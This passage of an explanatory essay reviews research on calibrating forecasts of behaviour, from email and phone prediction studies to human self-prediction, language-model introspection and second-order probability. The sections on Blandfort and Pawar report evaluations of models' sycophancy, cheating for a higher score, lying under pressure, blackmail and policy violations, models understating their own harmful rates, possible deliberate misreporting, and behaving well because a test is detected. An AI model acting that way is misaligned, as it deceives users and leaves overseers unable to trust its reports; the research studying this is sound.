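In the main test, 18 people each ran the program on their last 200 emails. They then judged whether ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions were true. The researchers chose the statements to cover different times and levels of confidence.

| Version | Judged true | Brier score | Score of a constant at the share judged true |
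|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Revision without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.20 |

The full system's ratings were hardly better than putting 76% beside every statement, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The researchers spread the sample across levels of confidence, so it may contain more low-rated statements than the program normally stores. The share of true statements and both scores could therefore differ in the full collection. The 76% figure also had an advantage because it was chosen after the results were known.

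The ratings were somewhat informative, since participants judged every statement rated 10 to be true. If the sample was spread evenly over the ten ratings, about 18 statements had a 10, and 18 out of 18 gives a Wilson interval of 82% to 100%. Retrieval improved the ratings. Without it, the program produced about as many true statements, but its ratings scored worse than a constant 50%, which always scores 0.25.

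A second test, in which five people let the program monitor their screens for five days, went less well. Participants judged 79% of the statements true, but the Brier score was 0.28 ± 0.04. Assigning 79% to every statement would have given a better score of 0.17. Shaikh and colleagues report that the error came from underconfidence, as one would expect from conservative ratings of evidence. A true statement with a rating of 4 adds 0.36 to the sum of squared errors, more than twice as much as a false statement with the same rating.

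They regard underconfidence as the safer fault, because an overconfident program might wrongly assume that it knows what the user wants. But caution has a cost when a program uses such figures to decide whether to help. Gumbo, an assistant that they built on the GUM, shows a suggestion if the probability that it is useful exceeds

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

B is the benefit of a useful suggestion, C_FP is the harm from a needless interruption, and C_FN is the harm from withholding needed help. The language model also estimates these, on a scale from 1 to 10. If B and C_FP are 6 and C_FN is 3, the threshold is 40%. If the model estimates a 30% chance when the true chance is 60%, Gumbo withholds a suggestion it should make.

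A more basic limit of both tests is that participants judged whether statements were true, but the program did not predict anything they later did. Participants accepted statements such as "is aware of the risks associated with investing", which is true of many people. Even a true and specific statement may predict little, because someone can be regularly distracted by ice cream recipes without looking at one this afternoon. To test the statement as a pattern, the program would have to name a condition and a period, such as "while writing, opens a recipe within two hours", and then count how often this happens.

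### Predicting a phone user's next actions

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later tested predictions against what people did next. They used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use, which a language model had labelled with some 360,000 actions. They trained a separate predictor for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. Each predictor used 16 consecutive actions to predict the next eight.

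Another language model scored each prediction's similarity to the real sequence from 0 to 1, and 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5. At that level, the main activity is usually right but some details or steps are wrong. The predictor's confidence came from a method that needs neither token probabilities nor a stated number:

1. Generate 20 predictions for the same moment.
2. Convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
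3. Measure how far the 20 lists lie from their average. The closer they are, the higher the confidence.
4. Rank the result against that person's other moments.

Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 25.9% matched. Confidence therefore helps somewhat to separate right predictions from wrong ones, but a rank at the 90th percentile doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. A developer would have to count how often predictions at each rank came true before storing the rank as a probability.

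The 17.1% isn't directly comparable with the 76% from the email test, because predicting eight actions is much harder than writing one true sentence. But it shows that a high share of accepted statements is little evidence that a program can predict behaviour.

### Likes on a news site

A confidence figure is easier to check when there are only two possible outcomes. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used reactions to comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. A model was given between 3 and 72 of a person's earlier likes and dislikes and predicted whether they liked or disliked the next comment. Its confidence came from the token probabilities of "1" and "0".

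They tested two models from the Ministral 3 family, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, both as released and after extra training on 57,185 reactions from 3,247 people. The test used 13,759 reactions from 783 other people. For comparison, a simple baseline stated each person's own past share of likes:

| Source of the figure | Predictions right | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
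| Person's own past rate | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| 3B model as released | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| 8B model as released | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3B model after training | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8B model after training | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 |

As released, both models did worse than the baseline on every measure in the table, and their Brier scores were worse than the score from always predicting 50%. The larger model was right more often than the smaller one but had a higher calibration error. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so the figure was little help in spotting mistakes.

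The baseline was weak. Some people had only three earlier reactions, and if all three were likes, the baseline predicted a 100% chance of another like. Shrinkage would probably have improved it. Likes made up 61% of all reactions in the data, so predicting a 61% chance of a like every time would give a Brier score of about 0.238. The trained models clearly beat that score too, and their gain wasn't only in calibration, since training also raised the 8B model's AUC from 0.59 to 0.83.

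As released, the 8B model became more accurate but less confident as it received more of a person's reactions. After training, longer histories raised both its accuracy and its confidence.

The two Ministral models are small, and three quarters of the comments were in Luxembourgish, so the poor results before training don't show how the largest current models would do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, was right 68.7% of the time without extra training, but Schwager and colleagues couldn't check its calibration because its token probabilities aren't available. The data also contain only comments that people reacted to, so a figure of 75% means a 75% chance of a like if the person reacts at all. Most readers presumably don't react to most comments.

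### Purchases marked as certain

Liu (2026), in *From Explicit Elements to Implicit Intent*, tested a system that uses data from a visit to an online shop to predict whether the visitor will buy something. A language model picks relevant signals, such as time spent on product pages, and works out their values. A fixed formula then combines these into a prediction and a confidence figure, which a reader could easily mistake for the model's own estimate.

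The system made no prediction for 11 of 50 visits. It was right about 22 of the other 39 (56%), while its average confidence was 72%. Always predicting "no purchase" would have been right for 31 of the 39 (79%).

The system marked 20 predictions 1.00, and 17 of them (85%) were right, so 1.00 didn't mean certainty. All 20 predicted "no purchase", which had a base rate of 79%. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for the 85% runs from 64% to 95%, so the system may have done no better than the base rate. Stating 79% for all 20 would have given a Brier score of 0.13, which is better than the 0.15 from stating 100%.

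Liu traces the 1.00 to the formula. If every sign of interest falls below its threshold, nothing counts in favour of a purchase, so the formula gives "no purchase" the maximum confidence. Predictions of a purchase need positive signals to accumulate, so the figures for those 19 predictions ranged from about 0.25 to 0.72. Only 5 were right. Liu says the confidence was never calibrated against actual errors, and presents the system as a way to make predictions easy to audit rather than to maximise their accuracy.

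### A predictor trained on bookkeepers' decisions

The most successful use of a separate predictor is in a bookkeeping service. A model assigns each transaction a category and other details, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects them. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed 541,621 of these decisions, made by 483 bookkeepers over six months. The bookkeepers confirmed 71% of the model's predictions.

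The researchers trained a predictor to estimate the chance of confirmation. It combines many small decision trees and adjusts their output by isotonic regression. Its inputs include

- the model's own confidence;
- how often reviewers had confirmed predictions for the same supplier, category and business;
- how unusual the amount was for that supplier.

The predictor had a calibration error of 0.037 on businesses it had not seen in training, using the general confirmation rate where it had no history. A constant prediction could match that error, so the AUC for separating confirmed from corrected transactions is better evidence. The predictor's AUC was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the model's own confidence. Recalibrating the model's confidence fixed its calibration but raised its AUC only to 0.672, so most of the improvement in AUC came from the predictor's additional information.

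The difference affects how much bad data reviewers miss. If they checked only the 20% of transactions with the lowest figures, they would miss 29.1% of all the transactions that reviewers had originally corrected using the predictor's figures, and 36.3% using the model's own confidence. With the predictor's figures, 92.5% of the transactions they checked would be among those corrected.

The figure forecasts whether a bookkeeper will confirm an entry. Confirmation is the right outcome to use for that forecast, but it is a weaker guide to whether the entry is correct. Sinha and Pandey identified one group of reviewers who rarely changed their own decisions, yet other reviewers overturned all but 5.2% of the group's corrections. The predictor learns from such corrections too, and a careless confirmation counts as a success. The training data also left out reviewers who had never corrected anything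 for a given business, so the figures may be too low for transactions those reviewers handle.

### Why the trained predictors did better

The strongest evidence that training on logged outcomes helps comes from the next-like study, which ran the same test on the same 8B model before and after training. Comparisons between studies are less informative because the studies differ in so many other ways. For example, the purchase predictions marked 1.00 were more accurate than the trained next-like model (85% against 76%), but only the next-like model clearly beat the base rate.

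A log of someone's actions isn't enough by itself to predict their behaviour well. In the phone study, ordinary training on each person's recorded actions produced predictions with an average similarity of only 0.21 to what the person did next. The same model scored 0.20 without training when it received examples from the person's past. The researchers' method, which rewarded predictions for resembling the person's next action and let the model look up its earlier reasoning, reached 0.38. Their data don't show how much each part contributed.

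The next-like and bookkeeping predictors also learned from many people at once. Ana receives too few messages to train a predictor on her alone, but a developer could train one on messages to thousands of people and give it Ana's recent replies as input. It could give a reasonable figure after her first few messages. The assistant would still have to check that figure against her replies, because a figure based on many people may not fit her.

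## Predicting one's own behaviour

The office could also ask Ana how often she answers morning messages within the hour, or ask the assistant how often it makes clients a promise it can't keep. Their answers would be *self-predictions*, forecasts that a person or program makes of its own behaviour or success. People tend to forecast their own good behaviour less accurately than other people's. When language models are asked about their own habits, they mostly describe how models like them behave in general. They do better on narrow questions about their next response.

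### The argument for privileged access

*Privileged access* means having information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. The argument for trusting self-predictions runs as follows:

1. What a person or program does depends partly on an internal state, such as Ana's intentions or a language model's parameters.
2. Its answers about itself can draw on that state.
3. An observer has only its past behaviour and general knowledge of similar people or programs.
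4. The internal state contains information about future behaviour that the observer's evidence doesn't.
5. The answers use this information without adding larger errors of their own.
6. Its figures about itself are therefore more accurate than an observer's.

Most people accept that internal states affect behaviour. They disagree about whether self-reports draw on those states, and whether they do so accurately enough to predict behaviour better than an observer could.

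People can predict their own behaviour accurately without knowing anything about themselves that others couldn't learn. Ana might say 80% because she has read the assistant's log, which a colleague could also read. Predicting her replies more accurately than a colleague with the same log would be better evidence of self-knowledge, but she might simply be the better forecaster. To test for that, both should also forecast the colleague's replies. If each predicts their own replies better than the other does, general skill can't be the whole explanation. It would also help if Ana's forecasts changed as soon as her habits did, before the log showed any difference.

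### People are more accurate about others

In several experiments, psychologists asked students whether they would do something generous or public-spirited, and whether others would. They then observed how many did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports these results from work with Nicholas Epley:

| Action | Said they would | Forecast for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
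| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The forecasts for others were also too high, but much closer.

As a group, people might overestimate how often they will do the right thing, but each person might still predict their own behaviour better than anyone else could. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, can test this. A higher value here means that forecasts better separate voters from non-voters, even if they are too high overall. In one of the voting studies, the correlation with actual behaviour was 0.51 for students' forecasts about themselves and 0.48 for forecasts by other students, who had only five pieces of information about each person's view of the election. Whatever else the students knew about themselves improved the correlation very little.

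People can also overlook the effect of circumstances when predicting their own behaviour. In another study Dunning describes, students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's rate to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. Their forecasts for others were more than 20 points too high, but they predicted the size of the drop almost correctly, though they didn't foresee it in their own behaviour.

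One reason for the optimism is that people don't apply base rates to themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, found that participants readily used information about how a population behaves to predict other people's behaviour, but were unwilling to use it to predict their own. People can neglect their own records in the same way. In Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. When they thought aloud, they mostly described how the work would go, not how long similar work had taken before. The bias disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect relevant past experience with the present task. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, similarly found that students were overconfident about how early they would hand in a class assignment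 but significantly more accurate about their classmates.

Being better at predicting others doesn't make people well calibrated about them. In *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990), students predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give in various situations, and stated a probability for each prediction. They were overconfident whether the peer was someone they had just interviewed or their roommate. In the same year, Vallone and colleagues found that students were overconfident when forecasting both their own actions and other people's. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the two sets of experiments together covered more than 10,000 judgments and showed roughly 10 to 15 percent overconfidence. At that level, students with an average confidence of 80% would be right about 65% to 70% of the time.

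These findings are consistent with Epley and Dunning's because the tasks differ. Estimating what share of students will buy a daffodil requires a base rate, which people judge fairly well. When predicting what one roommate will do, people are tempted to rely on their impression of that roommate, and they can be overconfident in it.

Self-prediction isn't always worse. Dunning notes that people have privileged insight into feelings they hide, such as doubt and anxiety. The optimism also varies by culture. Among children at a summer school on Mallorca, those from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as predicted. But Ana's reply times are observable, and she would like to be known for replying promptly, so her own figure is likely to be too high.

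### Models trained to predict themselves

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give two models exactly the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and isn't contained in or derived from training data. Their test works like this:

1. Record how model A responds to many short prompts.
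2. Train A to predict properties of these responses, such as the second word, from the prompt alone.
3. Train model B to predict the same properties of A's responses from the same records.
4. Compare the two on new prompts.

If a model's knowledge of its own behaviour comes only from records of that behaviour, a second model trained on the same records should predict it about as well. In the main comparison, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's responses correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on the same records. When the researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour by further training, its self-predictions followed the change, which an observer relying on the old records could not have tracked.

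The advantage was limited to simple cases. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted properties of longer responses or whether they would be *sycophantic*, that is, go along with a user's opinion.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that model A need not introspect to predict its own behaviour better than model B does, because models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in what they learn easily. The fairest comparison would therefore be with a model as similar to A as possible.

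In an online discussion, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers agrees that a model's response and its prediction of that response may arise from similar processes, and mentions "self-simulation". For example, a model asked for the second word of its response might compute part of the response internally and report that word. This would still count as introspection under the researchers' definition, but it would only help with questions the model can answer by working through a single response.

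Later work found an advantage in models without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict a given word of their own response, or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, without reasoning first. Two other tasks asked models to work backwards from a response, for example to identify which of five similar questions had produced it. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021; a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage).

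In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecasts matched the choices it made after reasoning more closely than its immediate answers did, so the forecasts weren't just its first reaction. But the other models hadn't been trained on the target's behaviour, which makes them weaker observers than Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o.

### How models describe their own habits

A figure such as "I give way to mistaken users 10% of the time" describes a rate across many responses. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such figures on nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, cheating for a higher score, tool misuse, lying under pressure, blackmail and two aspects of how an airline agent handles requests that its policy forbids. They tested six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three both with and without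 reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

Each evaluation was divided into conditions, and a rate was measured for each. For sycophancy, a condition was a subject such as law or physics, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user insisted on a different one. The model then forecast each rate, and the score was the correlation between forecasts and measured rates. A model that gave the same figure for every subject scored zero.

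The researchers chose the wording of the questions using one part of the data, fixed their main claims in advance, and evaluated the rest once. On these held-out conditions, the average correlations with a model's behaviour were:

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
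| The model about itself, with its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A separate model (Claude Sonnet 4), with the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates, averaged | +0.53 |

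More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself didn't. With the exact questions, the small difference between asking about "you" and asking about "capable AI agents in general" could easily be chance. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). If the answers drew on information about that particular model, they should have fitted its behaviour clearly better.

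These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated what share of the reliable variation in a model's rates was specific to that model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation any forecaster could reach, given measurement noise. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. The share was about 4% for factual knowledge, where models mostly do worse on the same subjects, but up to about 97% for the airline agent's policy violations. Self-reports from a description barely tracked those violations either (+0.01), although most of the variation in them was specific to each model.

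After the researchers removed what the other models' average could explain, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the evaluations of bias and sycophancy. It is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because it may partly reflect general question-reading skill that the other models don't share.

Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement.

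### Flattery, and answers that models might be withholding

Models gave different estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rates 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they put their own rates higher. Like the students in the daffodil example, the models erred in their own favour.

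Models may know their rates of behaviour but avoid admitting them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in, so it never had to admit to the sensitive one directly. They then compared the totals with and without that item. For the six smaller models, the rates estimated this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. The researchers also changed the incentives, but say they can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

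The test also leaves out cases where behaviour never varied, because it scores how well a model ranks conditions. GPT-5.5, for example, didn't take the harmful action once in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and related scenarios. A model that said "I would never do that" in those scenarios would have been right about its behaviour in the test, but the correlation wouldn't reflect that. The researchers also couldn't rule out that such models behaved well because they detected a test.

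### Training changes the behaviour too

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. One kind of training concerned *acquiescence*, the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question. They measured it as how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. Acquiescence varies greatly between models, so a general theory of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

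Training helped all four models. The correlation for DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecasts rose from −0.17 to about +0.7 on kinds of questions that weren't in its training. But training also changed the tendency being predicted, by an average of 0.27 for a Llama model and 0.05 for a Gemma model, so the Llama model had partly learned to describe its earlier behaviour. As with the figure that Ana learns about, the researchers would have to measure again and retrain, perhaps several times, to reach a stable point.

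The gains were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, with questions about the next response to a single prompt, and then tested whether it helped models describe their general habits:

| Model | Next response predicted correctly, before and after | Correlation of self-reported habits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | +0.18, +0.19 |
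| Qwen3 30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | +0.13, +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | +0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | +0.02, +0.04 |

The training greatly improved the predictions it targeted but barely improved the others. So even if Binder and colleagues' result is correct, it isn't a reason to trust a model's account of what it usually does.

### Would a different prompt change the answer?

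Questions about how a specific change would affect a model fall between predicting one response and predicting a general habit. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, how likely they are to be right, and how often some feature would appear in their output. The researchers then run each model repeatedly to check its predictions.

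High scores can be misleading here for the same reason as high hit rates. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure *skill*, which is the model's score minus the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour. The dummy always predicts the more common answer for a yes-or-no question and the average for a rate. In the example above, a model that scores 0.95 has a skill of zero.

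Current models have some skill at predicting their own behaviour but make simple mistakes. In one case, adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 read a programming exercise about nested brackets and estimated a 0.92 chance that its code would call at least one of a list of built-in functions. It explained that programmers would almost always use the function "max" for this. Only one of its five programs called a listed function, a rate of 0.20. With so few programs, the Wilson interval is wide (0.04 to 0.62), but a true rate of 0.92 would produce one or none only about once in 5,000 samples of five. Zeng and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show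 how common such errors are. The model based its explanation on what programmers usually do, which fits the view that it was applying general knowledge to itself.

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models on such questions. The training raised the overall skill of all three, and some of the gain carried over to types of question that weren't in the training. They then had models predict each other. A trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could. When Qwen was paired with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour on one type of question. The results depended at least as much on a model's general ability as on whether the behaviour was its own.

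### Will the current task succeed?

Agents often need to predict how likely they are to succeed at a task in progress. Suppose the assistant is arranging a meeting between Ana and a client in twenty steps. At each step it could continue, check something or hand the task to a person, and the choice depends on how likely it is to succeed.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains agents to state this probability at every step. If h is everything the agent has seen up to step t, and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds, the stated confidence c should satisfy

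$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Earlier methods trained confidence on whether the current step was correct, which is hard to define in a long task because many routes lead to the goal. For example, writing to Ana first and writing to the client first may both work. Only the final outcome gives a clear label, so Hathidara scores the confidence at every step against that outcome, normally with the Brier score.

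The difficulty is that confidence can appear to predict success for three unrelated reasons:

- the task is easy;
- this particular attempt is going well;
- the number of steps taken gives the outcome away.

Elapsed steps alone can produce a high AUC, which is easy to overlook. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps, failed ones run to a limit of 50, and an agent lowers its confidence by a fixed amount at every step, whatever happens. When a random step from a failed attempt is compared with one from a successful attempt, there is a four-fifths chance that the failed attempt's step comes after step 10 and so has the lower confidence. Otherwise, it ranks lower half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, even though the agent can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at any given step.

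To separate these effects, Hathidara looks at the first few steps alone, and also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. The main live test used a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on simulated household tasks of which it completed about 20%. The table gives AUCs for the first three steps, with the range across four versions of the reward:

| What the comparison covers | Before training | After training |
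|---|---|---|
| All steps from successful and failed attempts | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Different tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, its AUC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a second environment, a text game, training did improve forecasts for attempts at the same task during the first three steps.

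Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 after training, but most of the improvement may have come from learning the base rate. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Forecasts made early in an attempt were more useful. Among the most confident tenth of these, 49% came from successful attempts before training, compared with 56% to 66% afterwards.

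These experiments don't compare the agent with an outside observer. Someone with a log of which household tasks this agent usually fails might rank new tasks just as well as the agent does. On recorded attempts in three environments, an outside program using the untrained model's token probabilities predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. This suggests that the model contained useful information, as the argument for privileged access requires, but that its stated confidence didn't make full use of it. After training, the stated confidence predicted success better than the token probabilities did.

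### Narrow self-knowledge or a general theory

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might be able to predict something about their next response but little about their habits. When a model processes a prompt, the computation that will produce its response is already under way, so training may only have to link answers about the response to information already there. How often a model does something across hundreds of situations isn't part of any single computation, so the model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact, which further training could make out of date. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their nine evaluations are too few to test it.

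Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears if each view is right about a different question. The best evidence for privileged access comes from predictions of single responses, especially Binder and colleagues' finding that a model's self-predictions changed when its behaviour did. For general habits, the evidence suggests that models rely on a theory of how AI assistants behave and adjust it in a flattering direction when the question is about themselves. Zeng and colleagues' mixed results show that models don't reliably have an advantage in predicting themselves, even on a single prompt. To show convincingly that a model knows its own habits, a study would need the model to predict them better than a very similar model with the same records, on behaviour where the two differ.

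The assistant's own estimate of how often it makes bad promises is therefore a poor substitute for a count. If the office has no count yet, it could ask how often a capable AI assistant would make such promises. The answer should be as accurate as the assistant's own estimate and less flattering. Measured rates from similar models would probably be better, though they would not reflect anything peculiar to this assistant.

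## Confidence about one's own confidence

A count of Ana's replies is better evidence than anyone's impression of her, but the resulting 80% could still be wrong. Someone could ask how sure the assistant is of the 80%, and if the answer is 70%, how sure it is of the 70%. A *second-order probability* is a probability that another probability is correct, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs one. They also disagree about what people should do when they learn that they are often overconfident.

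### Savage's two objections

The statistician Leonard Savage raised two objections to second-order probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The first is an infinite regress. If the 80% needs a second figure because it might be wrong, the second might be wrong too and need a third, and so on.

The second objection is that the extra figure makes no difference to a bet. Suppose Ana's long-run rate is either 95% or 65%, and both are equally likely. The chance that she answers the next message within the hour is the average, 80%. Someone who is certain that her rate is 80% should make the same bet on that message. Pearl's two coins illustrate the same point.

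Haim Gaifman's theory of higher-order probabilities, from the 1980s, contains the principle behind this averaging. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains, Gaifman used an *expert function*, the probabilities of someone with maximal knowledge. If E(q) is the expert's probability for a claim q, then anyone who learned it should adopt it:

$$P(q \mid E(q) = x) = x \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad P(q) = \sum_x x \cdot P(E(q) = x)$$

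The second equation is the average that Savage described. It applies to a single claim, and the spread around the average starts to matter as soon as there are two:

| | Rate certainly 80% | Rate 95% or 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer is quick | 80% | 80% |
| Next two answers are both quick | 64% | 66% |
| Next answer is quick, after one slow one | 80% | 69% |

One slow answer makes the 65% rate much more likely than the 95% rate, so the forecast falls by 11 points. In general, the drop in the forecast after one miss is the variance of the possible rates divided by the chance of a miss, here 0.0225 / 0.2. A record of 4 out of 5 leaves a wider spread of possible rates than one of 400 out of 500, so one miss lowers the forecast much more.

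The same calculation answers most of the regress objection. Suppose someone finds it equally plausible that the 95% rate has a 50% or a 70% chance of being the true one. Averaging gives it a 60% chance, and every forecast about Ana's replies follows from that figure. For a single pattern, a third level of confidence therefore always reduces to the second. A third level is useful only when results from elsewhere bear on it, such as notes about other people showing that the assistant's estimates tend to be too high.

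### Resilience

Brian Skyrms, who defended second-order probabilities as meaningful, also proposed a measure that doesn't require them. The *resilience* of a probability is how well it holds up against things one might learn. For a list of possible findings e₁, e₂ and so on, none of which settles the question by itself,

$$\text{resilience} = 1 - \max_j \big|\,P(q \mid e_j) - P(q)\,\big|$$

With Laplace smoothing, 4 out of 5 has a resilience of 0.91 and 400 out of 500 has a resilience of 0.998 if the possible findings are a quick or a slow answer to one more message. But if the finding is what Ana's calendar shows, the resilience is only 0.70, even after 500 messages, because her rate is 90% when she is free and 50% in meetings, so the 80% could move by 30 points. A long record makes a figure less sensitive to more messages of the same kind, but a new kind of information can still change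 it substantially. Keynes's weight and the confidence score in NARS depend on the amount of evidence and would not show this sensitivity.

### Dawid's theorem

Someone who forecasts Ana's replies every day might also wonder whether the forecasts are calibrated. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is *coherent* if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets they consider fair is certain to lose money.

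The forecaster states a probability each day, knowing all earlier outcomes. A tester picks an unlimited number of days to check, by any rule that decides on each day before its outcome is known. One rule might pick every day with a forecast close to 80%. The forecaster must then be certain that the average forecast on those days and the share of predictions that come true will draw together. The proof works as follows:

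1. Call the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast the day's error. By the forecaster's own probabilities, its expected value is zero.
2. The errors therefore add up like winnings from fair bets. Picking days in advance can't make a fair bet favourable.
3. Multiply the first chosen error by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on. No error has a variance above 1/4, so the variance of the weighted total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41.
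4. A running total of fair bets with limited variance settles down to a finite value, with probability one.
5. A standard result, Kronecker's lemma, then implies that the plain average of the errors shrinks to zero.

The certainty applies only to the infinite long run. A forecaster who gives each message an independent 80% chance of a quick answer must still give a 20% chance to getting 14 or fewer quick answers from the next 20 messages, and a 1% chance to getting 70 or fewer from the next 100.

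The theorem creates a problem when the forecaster's record is bad. Suppose the forecaster has said 80% on 1,000 mornings and only 600 of the answers were quick. The sensible response is to start saying 60%. But the forecaster knew the earlier outcomes each time, and the 80% was supposed to take them into account, so Dawid concludes that anyone who recalibrates such forecasts is being incoherent. He doubted that there could be a coherent forecaster whose probabilities already allowed for its own calibration record, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that there can't.

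Dawid's confidence in coherence as a universal standard was "shaken". Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the article, accepted the theorem and found its conclusion reasonable. Coherence is a mild requirement, and someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day meets it. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has worked out in advance how to respond to every possible discovery, which no person could do.

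The result depends on feedback. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), forecasters who get no feedback and regard a set of events as interchangeable expect to be calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent. An assistant that writes fifty notes in one evening and marks them all 80% is closer to this case. It can coherently allow for a shared error, such as a 50% chance that 95% of the predictions will come true and a 50% chance that only 65% will. But expecting the figures to be too high on average would be incoherent, because it should then have lowered them.

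### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) objects to a related family of theorems about convergence to the truth. As Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* explains, these theorems imply that someone who updates by Bayes' theorem must believe they will converge to the truth about any hypothesis concerning an endless sequence of observations.

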